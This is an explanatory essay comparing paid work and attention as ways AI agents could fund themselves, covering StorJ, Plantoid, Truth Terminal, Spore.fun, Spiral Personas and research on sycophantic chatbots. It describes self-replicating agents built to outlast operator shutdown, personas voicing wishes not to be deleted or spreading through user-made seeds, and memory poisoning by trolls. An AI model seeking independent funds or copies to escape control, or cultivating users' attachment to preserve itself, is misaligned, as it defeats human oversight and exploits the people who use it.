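# How AI Agents Could Fund Themselves: Paid Work Compared with Attention

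## What does it mean for an AI to fund itself?

An AI system funds itself when its income covers its running costs and it directs the spending. Whoever pays for a system's computing can normally shut it down by stopping payment, so a system that pays its own bill no longer depends on one person's willingness to keep it running.

Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies rent out these models and charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A language model can play a persona, a stable character with its own name, voice and stated aims. An agent is a language model that a programmer has connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and can stop it.

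Banks require account holders to prove their identity, and a program has no identity documents. A cryptocurrency wallet does not require proof of identity. Any person or program that holds its secret key controls the money in it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026), a proposal for financial systems built around AI agents, notes that anyone can generate these keys without approval from a government or sponsor. Designs for self-funding programs have relied on cryptocurrency for this reason since well before modern language models.

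### Two early designs

In *StorJ*, the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell (2011) imagined a file-storage program that would pay for its own hosting. A customer would send enough bitcoin for 24 hours of storage and one download, then upload the file. Each further day of storage and each byte transferred would reduce the balance. Once the balance fell below zero, the program would block downloads, and it would eventually delete the file if nobody added more bitcoin. The program would use its revenue to rent space from a second hosting company and start another copy of itself there.

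Maxwell conceded that software of the time could not find new hosting companies on its own, so he proposed that the program buy the knowledge from people. Someone who knew how to install StorJ on a new host would offer the instructions and put up the full cost of the new copy. StorJ would repay that investment with interest only after the copy had succeeded with real customers. Maxwell's essay described a design. A separate storage company, Storj, later took its name from his idea, as Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network* explains.

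Primavera De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar, began the Plantoid project in 2015. A Plantoid is a metal sculpture of a plant with its own Bitcoin wallet. She describes the project in the collection that opens with Catlow's *Artists Re:Thinking the Blockchain Introduction*. Visitors who like the sculpture can send it a small sum, and it responds with lights, music and movement. When the balance reaches a threshold, a smart contract (a program that runs on a shared ledger and that no single party can alter or switch off) opens a call for artists to propose the next Plantoid. The donors vote on the proposals, with votes weighted by how much each donor gave, and the winning artist receives the bitcoin to build it.

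CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce* reported only $3.38 in online tips for the first sculpture in 2015, when it had no good public site. The project continued, and Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid14* lists a fourteenth sculpture from 2023, but the number of sculptures does not show how much of their cost came from tips.

### Covering the costs

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, turn the idea into a condition that one can check. An agent breaks even when its expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, is at least equal to its operating costs over the same period:

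E(R) ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here R is total revenue, and E(R) is its expected value. The costs on the right are these:

- C_inf is inference, the cost of running the language model, whether the agent pays a company by the token or rents the chips.
- C_tool is the price of outside services that the agent calls on, such as a paid database or a second model.
- C_cloud pays for the server on which the agent's own program runs, and for storage.
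- C_tx is the fees for moving cryptocurrency.
- C_retry is the cost of failure: the model calls and tool calls that an agent wastes on unsuccessful attempts.

Retries consume inference and tools, so invoices for those two costs already include retries, and adding them separately would count them twice. The sum also omits human labour. An operator who repairs an agent without pay is subsidising it, and the agent can appear to break even only because nobody has charged for the repairs.

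An agent can also run out of money even if its expected income exceeds its costs. Suppose an agent costs $168 a week and has an even chance each week of earning $400 or nothing. It earns $200 a week on average, so it passes with $32 to spare, but if it starts with no money, it has a one-in-two chance of being unable to pay for its first week. Qu and colleagues therefore have the agent hold reserves. They also argue that it need not be profitable all the time or at everything, since income from a narrow kind of task or an occasional good period could cover its costs.

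Two figures they cite allow a rough calculation. One is an unverified claim in a LinkedIn post that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. The other is a vendor's claim that its model costs about $1 an hour to run. Running it continuously for a 168-hour week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for tools, cloud services, transactions and retries.

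The figure of a dollar an hour may understate what an agent costs to run. The AI developer MiniMax quotes it for its M2.5 model producing 100 tokens a second, and quotes $0.30 an hour at half that speed, which would cut the weekly bill to about $50. Both figures suit a model that mostly writes, but an agent mostly reads, because at each step its software feeds the model the history of the task again, and the provider charges for that text too. MiniMax reports that on a standard test of software repair, M2.5 used 3.52 million tokens and took 22.8 minutes per task. At the company's list prices for the faster version ($0.30 per million tokens read, $2.40 per million written), work at that rate would cost roughly $3 an hour, or $500 a week, before any discount for text that the provider has kept from an earlier step.

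Blog posts take less work. If each post were 2,000 tokens long, writing all 2,000 posts would cost under $10 and take about eleven hours. The agent could therefore make a comfortable profit or lose about $300 on the same $200 of revenue, depending on how much it reads and checks before publishing. Qu and colleagues give no costs for the blogging agent, and they complain that the field lacks tests that measure revenue and cost together.

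### Four levels of independence

Breaking even is one step toward what Qu and colleagues call a "self-sovereign agent", a system that sustains itself without continuing human participation. They describe four levels of progress toward it.

At Level 1 the agent is a capable tool. A human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can shut it down by stopping the process or cancelling a password. At Level 2 the agent holds and spends its own funds and meets the break-even condition. It still depends on a particular host or account, so anyone who shuts that down disables the agent, however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can set up copies of itself elsewhere faster than others remove them. At Level 4 it can also revise its own strategies, tools and code when a platform changes its rules or a source of income ends, testing each change before adopting it.

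Self-funding, as the term is used here, begins at Level 2. Independent agents, which fund themselves and which no operator still directs or can easily stop, belong to the upper levels. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, but they counted some partial cases, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

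The levels are ordered for convenience, and real systems need not reach them in that order. If someone had built StorJ, it would have covered its own costs and copied itself with almost no ability to adapt. A program could also spread on stolen computing power without earning anything.

None of the levels requires the agent to have wishes of its own. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents whose developer sets the goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and leaves the agent to choose the means. Some developers have already made survival the goal. Bankless, a cryptocurrency outlet, describes an open-source agent called the Automaton whose program stops when its wallet is empty.

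### Two routes to an income

The break-even condition applies to money from any source, but what an agent must do to keep the money coming depends heavily on the source. The two main sources are paid work and attention.

On the service route, an AI system earns money by delivering goods or work that the buyer wants for its own sake. The buyer can check the delivery against the order, for example by confirming that the file is still stored, the code runs, or the parcel has arrived. On the attention route, people pay because a persona amuses or flatters them, because they have grown attached to it, or because they are speculating on its fame. They receive an experience or a hope of profit, and have no specification to check it against. StorJ is a clear example of the service route. The Plantoid, which has a body and a manner but not much of a voice, is close to the attention route.

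When paid work and attention look alike, it helps to ask whether the payer would be just as content with the same output from an anonymous program. Someone who needs a contract translated would be, but someone who has followed a character for a year would not.

An AI persona that plays video games on a live stream and collects tips and subscriptions earns its income through attention. Viewers can watch other competent players for free, and they pay because they like this one. If a drinks company pays the same persona to mention its product, the company is buying a service on agreed terms, though only a persona with an audience can sell that service.

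A subscription to an AI companion is harder to classify as paid work or attention. The subscriber pays for listed features, perhaps a longer memory or a voice, and can check that they work. The payment is for a service if the subscriber would switch to a cheaper companion with the same features, and out of attachment if they would stay because the new companion would be somebody else. Companion products depend on attached customers, so their income counts as attention income unless there is evidence that customers shop around. The later Plantoids raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid16* describes a sculpture that generates animated poetry in return for cryptocurrency. The buyer receives a poem for the payment, but might not have paid a plain website for the same one.

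With advertising, the payer and the audience are different people. *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire makes $700,000* (Roytburg, 2025) profiles Adavia Davis, who runs a business in mass-produced AI-generated videos, many of them background material that viewers barely watch. Advertisers in such a market buy views, which they can count, and no character needs to be involved. Income from faceless videos or machine-written blog posts therefore falls on the service route. This classification is awkward because advertisers are still buying people's attention in the everyday sense, and a reader who cares mainly about the effects on audiences might reasonably choose the attention route instead. Advertising income does belong on the attention route when the audience comes for a persona.

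If an agent that works for charity passes on a donation in full, the donation is not the agent's income and cannot pay for its computing. If donors let the agent keep a share because it does useful work cheaply, they are buying a service on behalf of the people it helps. If they give because they enjoy watching an AI try to do good, and would not have given the same sum through an ordinary web form, the agent raised the money through attention.

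Theft and fraud are a third source of money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illicit work pays better than lawful work, even if its developer never intended this, and they point to the existing use of language models for spam, phishing and other manipulation. Such money can satisfy the break-even condition, but it is neither service nor attention income. Both of those depend on a payer who gets roughly what they meant to pay for, whereas victims of theft or fraud either never agreed to pay or were deceived about what they were paying for. Fraud can resemble either route, as when a fake freelancer takes a deposit and delivers nothing, or someone feigning romantic interest asks for help with an invented hospital bill. An agent commits fraud when it lies about what the payer will receive or where the money will go, but not when it merely flatters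 the payer insincerely.

### Attracting, holding and spending

An AI funds itself only if it decides how its money is spent and its income covers its costs. Reports that an AI "made" money often don't distinguish between attracting the money, holding it, and deciding how to spend it.

In Davis's business, machine-made videos attract the income, but a person owns and spends it. The Plantoid goes a step further because its wallet holds the tips, but the donors vote on what the money buys and the contract carries out their decision. In StorJ, the program would have attracted, held and spent the money itself, following rules that Maxwell had sketched in advance.

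Xu argues that today's agents cannot own assets or receive payments directly, because a human intermediary always holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. Qu and colleagues treat wallets that agents control themselves as existing technology. These positions are compatible if one separates legal ownership, which no agent has, from practical control, which belongs to whoever has the key. But the person who created an agent's wallet may have kept a copy of its key, in which case both the person and the agent can empty the wallet. To address this, Xu proposes secure hardware that can prove to outsiders that the key has never been exposed.

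An agent can also have more or less control over spending. An agent with a company card and a monthly limit chooses its purchases, but the operator can cancel the card. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for agents that copy themselves, which differ mainly in how much the developer can take back.

| Case | What attracts the money | Who or what holds it | Who decides the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
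| Davis's videos (Roytburg) | Machine-made videos | Davis | Davis |
| Plantoid | The sculpture | The sculpture's wallet | Donors, by weighted vote |
| StorJ, as imagined (Maxwell) | File storage | The program's wallet | The program, by set rules |
| Shared wallet (Qu and colleagues) | All the copies | One wallet that the developer set up | The copies, unless the developer withdraws the funds |
| Dual wallet (Qu and colleagues) | Each copy | A private wallet, plus one shared with the developer | The copy for its own upkeep; the developer can draw on the surplus |
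| Independent wallets (Qu and colleagues) | Each copy | That copy's own wallet | That copy |

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and dual wallets to appear first, because both pay the developer. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the agents from running by withdrawing the money. With a dual wallet, the developer gives up most of that control, collecting a share of the surplus while each agent keeps the funds it needs to continue.

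## How have AI entertainers brought in money?

AI entertainers have received gifts from admirers, cryptocurrency tokens that traders created in their honour, and subscriptions and tips from live-stream viewers. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Qu and colleagues counted among their partial examples of a self-sovereign agent. Its posts attracted a fortune on paper, but its creator, and later a foundation, held the wallet, and people decided what to buy and sell.

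### Truth Terminal and its first grant

Truth Terminal grew out of a hobby of Andy Ayrey, whom The Information describes as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. In March 2024, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, he started Infinite Backrooms, a project in which two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other. Ayrey told Pirate Wires, an online publication that profiled him in 2025, that the copies produced about 9,000 conversations. In one of them, they invented a mock religion around "goatse", an obscene photograph from the shock sites of the early web.

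Ayrey then tried to train a model on his own side of such conversations, so that it could keep Claude talking in his place. Agnew reports in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that Ayrey started from Llama 70b, an openly available model, and used only about 500 megabytes of text. A coding mistake filled the training data with things Ayrey had said that made Claude refuse. The resulting character was crude, funny and hungry for attention, and it wrote about not wanting to be deleted. Such lines are part of the persona and don't show that the model wished for anything.

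Blockworks dates the bot's account on X (formerly Twitter) to June 17, 2024. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of its first few dozen followers, and he negotiated with it in public posts on July 8 and 9. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it lost the ability to earn. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Walker (2024) reports in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* that the bot promised in its posts to spend the money on computing, upgrades, an online chat room and some human help.

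Andreessen's grant was attention income because he received nothing that he could check against an order. It may not have been the bot's income, however. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that he was knowingly giving the money to Ayrey, who owned the project and could change its code or shut it down at any time. On this view, both men were playing up the bot's independence as a joke.

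The $50,000 grant could probably have paid for nearly two years of the bot's computing. A busy agent costs roughly $3 an hour at MiniMax's prices, or about $26,000 for a year of continuous operation. A bot that mostly writes short posts might cost less. The estimate doesn't include Ayrey's own work, which was considerable.

### Who created GOAT?

On October 10, 2024, a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, appeared on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a memecoin (a cryptocurrency token whose price rests on jokes, publicity and speculation). Truth Terminal endorsed the token. Within a week, GOAT's market capitalization (its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens) was more than $300 million, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). Pirate Wires puts the peak at $1.3 billion.

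The evidence indicates that the bot did not create the GOAT token. Protos reports Ayrey's statement that neither he nor the bot created it. The Information and Blockworks attribute it to an unnamed "someone" or "somebody", Pirate Wires to "a crypto bro", and Agnew to crypto traders. But a story soon spread that an AI had taken Andreessen's money, launched its own coin and become rich. A version of it appears in an academic paper: *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) states that the bot issued GOAT itself.

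These accounts may all go back to Ayrey, who had a legal motive for denying that he had issued a speculative asset, but there is also a technical reason to believe him. Creating a token requires a wallet to sign a transaction, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*, published less than two weeks after the bot received its first GOAT, reports that Truth Terminal had not yet been given the power to sign transactions. It also reports that traders launched GOAT before coaxing the chatbot into giving them a wallet address on Solana, the blockchain that GOAT uses. Arkham adds that the bot relied on people to set up the wallet.

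So an anonymous trader probably minted GOAT, while the bot supplied the idea and the publicity. In July, the bot's posts had mentioned launching a token. Pirate Wires reports that it later said it would keep writing about "Goatseus Maximus" until it existed. After the coin was created, the bot promoted it without prompting from Ayrey, according to The Information.

People who bought GOAT were paying other traders, not Truth Terminal, which got its tokens as gifts. On October 15, Arkham counted 1.93 million GOAT in the bot's wallet, worth about $635,000, along with some $20,000 in other memecoins. Judging by GOAT's price and market capitalization, there were about a billion tokens, so the bot held roughly 0.2% of the supply. The Daily Dot, checking claims at the time that the coin had made the bot rich, found a wallet worth nearly half a million dollars, all of it from traders' donations.

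### How much did Ayrey control?

Ayrey's descriptions of his part in the posts can seem inconsistent. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes him in October 2024 as saying that the bot wrote all of its own tweets and that he did not insert messages into its prompts. Blockworks's timeline reports that he approved the posts before they appeared. Walker had described the same arrangement in July, with Ayrey prompting the model and then posting its replies.

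His interview with Agnew reconciles these accounts, because the model wrote the words and Ayrey chose which of them the public saw. A language model can continue a text in many ways. Ayrey explained that he picked among the continuations and had the model keep writing from the ones he chose, working toward novelty. He also told Pirate Wires that he did not let Truth Terminal tweet some things.

Choosing which of a bot's drafts to publish can steer it almost as well as writing its posts. If a model drafts nine posts about poetry and one praising a token, a curator who publishes only the last one has made the bot a token promoter. Blockworks noted that hundreds of people had been promoting their coins to the bot for months, and its writer guessed that Ayrey had nudged it toward Andreessen. The Information said the bot endorsed GOAT unprompted, but Ayrey could still have approved a post he had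 not asked for.

ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that in October 2024 Ayrey announced that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body. He said he would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent process for governing them. He also held 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth about $490,000, which other people had given him. He said he had not traded these tokens because it would be unfair given how much he knew about how the bot worked. He was therefore approving posts that could move the price of a token he owned, and the main safeguard was his own restraint.

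The bot's posts could move the price of GOAT. On October 20 Truth Terminal misspelled the word "groups", and some traders took the error as proof that a person was behind the account. The Defiant reports that GOAT fell by nearly 60 percent, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. The bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth about $405,000 at the low and about $750,000 after the recovery. Ayrey said the model's spelling got worse the longer it read posts on X, because it began to imitate them.

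The sell-off also shows that buyers were speculating on the fame of an AI character, because the same joke was worth less to them if its author was human. GOAT is therefore clearly a case of funding through attention.

### Why market value is not spendable income

A token's market capitalization is the price of the latest trade multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, even if that trade was for a few dollars. An agent needs money that its hosting company will accept, so it must find buyers for its tokens, and a large sale pushes the price down.

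Many memecoins trade through a liquidity pool, a program that holds a reserve of the token and a reserve of some more widely accepted currency and swaps one for the other automatically. In the usual design, if the pool holds x tokens and y dollars' worth of currency, each trade leaves the product x × y unchanged, apart from fees. The price of a token is y/x, and someone who sells n tokens receives:

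y × n / (x + n)

Suppose a token has a supply of one billion and a price of $0.0005, which gives it a market capitalization of $500,000, and its trading pool holds 100 million tokens and $50,000. An agent that owns another 100 million tokens has $50,000 worth at the current price, but it would receive only $25,000 if it sold them all. The sale would lower the price by three-quarters and the market capitalization to $125,000. If everyone outside the pool sold, they would receive a total of $45,000 for tokens worth $450,000 at the original price.

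New buyers can put more money into the pool, so a seller who waits may get more. An agent that has supplied the pool's reserves also earns a fee on each trade, for as long as people keep trading. Neither source of money lets an agent quickly sell a large holding for its full market value.

Fartcoin, another token that Truth Terminal's posts inspired, is an extreme example. Its creator bought about 67 million tokens for two SOL, Solana's own currency, and sold them within 30 seconds for just over five. DL News calculated the profit at about $600. In January 2025, when Fartcoin's market value peaked at almost $2.5 billion, the same tokens would have been worth about $168 million. Selling them at the peak would have brought in far more than $600, but probably far less than $168 million, because selling so many tokens at once would have pushed down the price.

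Much of Truth Terminal's wealth had the same weakness. Blockworks compared its wallet to a billboard, because anyone with a coin to promote could send some to the address, where curious traders would notice it. Within weeks the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them without real value. Traders also found an outline for a coin called SCOOP in the old conversations between the two Claudes, created the coin, and sent the bot half the supply, as the text specified. An owner of half the supply has very few people to sell to, and the value of the bot's holding fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million in one morning.

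### The foundation and the Fartcoin sale

Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that by January 2025 Truth Terminal's wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper. By her figures, one donated kind, BORI, accounted for over $25 million of that. She notes that selling the tokens readily would essentially have killed the projects behind them.

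Ayrey and a financial committee therefore looked for a private buyer. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that on January 21 they sold 15 million Fartcoin to an anonymous party, who had to agree not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. At the market price two days later, the tokens would have been worth about $22 million, but neither Vasileva nor ChainCatcher gives the price the buyer paid. The committee used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT, another memecoin, to hold for the long term.

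The same month, Ayrey set up a foundation to hold the wallet and the project's intellectual property. According to Pirate Wires, the foundation allows the AI to enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Tax was one motive, and Vasileva reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey liable for tax on their paper value. Someone in his position could owe tax in cash on tokens that nobody would buy at the quoted price.

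Ayrey said that the foundation had enough capital to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run language models. He called the foundation a short-term arrangement on the way to making Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. If the foundation did buy GPUs, the bot's fame would have earned the money for its own computing, but people would still be choosing the purchases. According to Pirate Wires, the bot repeatedly offered in conversation to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money, but it could not transfer any tokens because people controlled the wallet.

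### Spore.fun

Spore.fun comes closest to testing whether personas can support themselves through speculation without a human holding their keys. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing hardware, launched it on December 25, 2024. This hardware, the kind Xu recommends for agents' wallets, is designed to hide the program and its secret keys even from the machine's owner. Hu and Rong followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected the first agent's posts, traced transactions on Solana and held two interviews with core developers.

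Each agent's life followed a fixed sequence:

1. The agent issued its own token on Pump.fun, opened an account on X and began posting jokes, price announcements and replies.
2. It paid rent for its hardware out of the treasury that the token had raised.
3. If the token reached a valuation of $500,000 within a set period, such as 14 days, the software copied the agent's settings, altered some of them at random, and launched one or more children with their own wallets and tokens.
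4. If the token fell short, the agent deleted itself and any remaining money went into a communal treasury.

The altered settings included how often an agent posted and how it worded its prompts. The second generation had two agents, Adam and Eve. The third had six, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its token had a market capitalization of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072.

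Snipers, which are traders and automated programs that watch for new tokens, caused the first setback. Because blockchain records are public, snipers could see the wallets that funded each launch, and they bought up the cheap initial supply as soon as a child agent's token appeared. Ordinary buyers could get none of it, so few people could trade the new agent's token. Hu and Rong write that this sniping wiped out Generation 1 but that the original agent survived, so "Generation 1" probably refers to the first attempts at launching children.

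The developers' first patch spread the funds over seven candidate launches and kept the one with the least sniper activity, but legitimate buyers complained that this looked like a planned scam. A later version launched candidates at random times, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying, and published a token's address only once the early trading looked natural.

Trolls also attacked the agents through their memory. The software stored every reply and mention an agent received and drew on them when it wrote new posts. Trolls found that an agent would begin to repeat an insult if they sent it often enough. Audiences can easily sabotage an entertainer that learns from them, and an agent that earns money from attention cannot simply stop reading its replies. Of the 17,214 posts that Hu and Rong collected from the original agent, 16,268 were replies to other accounts.

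Adam and Eve had identical settings but had read different conversations, and within about two weeks their posts had diverged. When a developer proposed letting the public contribute to the design of their offspring, Adam posted against the idea and Eve posted in favor of it. Tong wrote two sets of rules for their descendants based on these posts. Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, so most would fail but a few might succeed spectacularly. Eve's would cap individual contributions and reserve fixed parts of the treasury for trading, operating costs and a share of profits for the parent. Hu and Rong attribute the split to chance and to the agents' stored conversations, and explicitly not to intention.

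Spore.fun is weak evidence about the break-even condition because its threshold measured valuation. An agent could reach a $500,000 valuation with little money to pay for computing, and another could be eliminated with enough cash for months of it. Hu and Rong report neither the agents' hardware bills nor their income over time. The most useful financial figure they give is the survivor's $114,072. How long that would last depends on how much of it was in memecoins rather than currency a hosting company would accept.

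The experiment is more informative about how such agents fail. All thirteen children were gone within five months. One of the developers recalled that the market was so hot at the start that speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed, before either agent had time to build an audience. Later generations arrived after the novelty had worn off and the memecoin market had cooled. The original agent may have outlived its descendants because it was famous, but with only one survivor, we can't separate the effect of its fame from that of its settings or luck.

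The agents probably also relied on human help to survive. The project's rules limited people to watching, trading, talking to the agents and voting on proposals, but the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice and kept a switch that could terminate any agent. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much shielding are living in the wild or in a terrarium. Still, each agent's key stayed inside the hardware and the agent paid its rent from its own treasury, so Spore.fun went further toward self-funding than Truth Terminal did. Its agents, like Maxwell's StorJ, spent their money mostly by following set rules.

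### Live streamers

Neuro-sama is an AI character that plays games, sings and chats with viewers on Twitch, a live-streaming site. Viewers pay ordinary money through subscriptions and tips. Twitch pays the account holder, so the money goes to the programmer known as Vedal, who built Neuro-sama and runs the channel.

Subscriptions suit the break-even condition much better than tokens do. If 10,000 people each paid $5 a month for such a channel and the site kept half, the operator would receive $25,000 a month and could spend all of it. Traders could not suddenly halve this income, but it would shrink if viewers got bored and cancelled.

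As with Davis's videos, the income does not give the AI more control. Neuro-sama could earn many times its running costs, and it would still be entirely up to Vedal whether to switch it off.

| Case | What attracted the money | Who or what held it | Who decided the spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal, 2024 | The bot's posts and fame | Ayrey | Ayrey |
| Truth Terminal, from January 2025 | The same | A foundation | Ayrey and a financial committee |
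| Spore.fun | Speculation on each agent's token | The agent's wallet, inside secure hardware | Set rules, which the developers could revise |
| Neuro-sama | Viewers' liking for the character | Vedal | Vedal |

### What the income depended on

Money from tokens arrived in bursts. Truth Terminal received one large grant in July 2024, little for the next three months, and then many donated tokens in October. Spore.fun's agents attracted most of their buyers when they were created. Qu and colleagues recommend keeping reserves, but reserves held in memecoins are little help because they lose value at the same time as income falls.

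The bots funded by tokens, Truth Terminal and the Spore.fun agents, also relied on a single platform, X, to reach their audience. X's rules on automated accounts allow it to restrict or suspend them. Secure hardware that protects an agent's key cannot restore an audience lost this way. A streamer on Twitch depends on that platform in much the same way.

A bot that earns money by talking to strangers needs someone to protect it from them. Pirate Wires reports that a hacker in Australia got into Ayrey's accounts, used them to swindle people with tokens, and gambled away the proceeds in online casinos. Truth Terminal once tweeted about a token because another account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter so that the bot would see fewer posts about cryptocurrency. If the bot had controlled its own wallet before then, similar threats might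 have been enough to make it empty the wallet.

Some of that protection was free because the persona had won over the person providing it. Ayrey told Agnew that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. A bookkeeping program is unlikely to inspire such help. This unpaid labour does not appear in any wallet, but it reduces the money a persona needs. It may matter even more for characters whose users feel attached to them, such as the mystical chatbot personas that Adele Lopez calls Spiral Personas.

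## Can flattery and attachment pay for an AI persona?

Attached users pay the companies that run AI personas, and in August 2025 their complaints helped persuade OpenAI to restore a language model it had withdrawn. There is much less evidence that people will pay to keep a particular persona running. In experiments, people liked flattering chatbots and said they would return to them, but the main studies measured intentions or time spent, not payments.

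### Spiral Personas

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting online on behalf of characters that they said had "awakened" in the chatbot. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes searching hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. She did not use AI to find or record cases, in case it sabotaged the results. She called the characters Spiral Personas because their texts constantly mentioned spirals as a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth.

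Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, then a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used through ChatGPT. Lopez suspects that a March 27 update was responsible. Many observers blamed a late-April version notorious for flattery, but the rise had started before that version came out. ChatGPT also began remembering past chats on April 10, and users said this strengthened the effect.

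Some users started with a "seed", a short prompt meant to bring out such a persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked, even on the newer GPT-5. In other cases GPT-4o produced the persona without a seed. The persona typically claimed to be self-aware and often gave its user a title, such as "Flamebearer". Many of the relationships became romantic, although Lopez did not find that an interest in romantic role-play made people more susceptible. The strongest predictors she noticed were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism.

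The users then did much unpaid work. They introduced their personas on Reddit with long manifestos. The stated aim of many manifestos was to get the personas' ideas into the training data of future models. Some users wrote and tested new seeds for other people to try. They saved "spores", files that describe a persona in enough detail to bring it back in a new chat or on another company's model. They also built forums and websites and campaigned for AI rights. By the summer, some accounts were posting almost nothing written by a person.

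Lopez could find only people who posted in public, so her cases can't show how common such personas were or what the private ones were like. She judged that most of the personas harmed their users, mainly because they tended to reinforce false beliefs.

One commenter on her essay objected that the users' behavior needs no special explanation, because someone who believes a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help it. Lopez replied that the personas had also encouraged an inflated sense of importance in their users. Either motive could lead people to give money, as happens with charities and religious movements.

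None of the cases in Lopez's essay involves money, however. One likely reason is that a persona inside ChatGPT has nowhere to receive it, whereas Truth Terminal had a public wallet address. OpenAI was also already supplying the computing power. Lopez speculates that the personas would want their own computing budget so they could think and talk to one another without waiting for a user. She also offers to store personas that readers send her and perhaps to run them together, if she can find funding. In that arrangement, a person would raise the money and decide how to spend it.

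### GPT-4o's return and retirement

Users can also support a persona indirectly, by paying or protesting to get a company to keep the underlying model available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Lopez reports that many people in the Spiral communities grieved as if a friend or lover had died. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that OpenAI then brought the model back for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) says the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, while Lopez puts the return a few days after the removal.

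OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to other models, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Both inconvenience and attachment therefore contributed to the reversal. Customers often protest when a company withdraws something they like, which could be enough to explain the campaign, though Lopez half-suspects that the model had found a way to survive by inspiring it.

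The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. A company in this position has a financial reason to keep an old model if:

n × q × p ≥ K

Here n is the number of subscribers who use the model, q is the share of them who would cancel without it, p is the monthly price, and K is the monthly cost of keeping the model available. Lopez cites a 2025 figure of 190 million daily ChatGPT users, and 0.1 percent of that is 190,000 people. At $20 each, they would pay $3.8 million a month. If only one in ten would cancel, keeping GPT-4o would protect $380,000 of that. OpenAI has not published q or K, so this example only illustrates how a large and devoted following could still be too small to save a model.

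OpenAI says feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Customers thus helped preserve some of GPT-4o's manner of speaking after the model was gone, but they had no say over whether a particular persona survived.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o also remained available to programmers, who pay by the token. Someone with a spore could therefore pay for a persona's computing directly, using GPT-4o or another model. This need not cost much, because a companion uses computing only when somebody talks to it. At the MiniMax prices quoted earlier, a persona that writes 100 replies a day, reading 10,000 tokens of history and writing 300 tokens each time, would cost about 37 cents a day, or $11 a month.

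So a single devoted user could cover a persona's costs for the price of an ordinary subscription. But the persona would then depend entirely on that person's willingness to keep paying, and self-funding is supposed to remove that kind of dependence. The persona would need many payers or its own savings to avoid this.

### Do people come back to a chatbot that flatters them?

Sycophancy, in research on chatbots, means excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that, overall, the models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

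In the most realistic of these experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic version rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 percent higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. In another experiment, a warm and informal style did not significantly change whether people expected to return, which suggests that agreement attracts people more than a friendly tone does.

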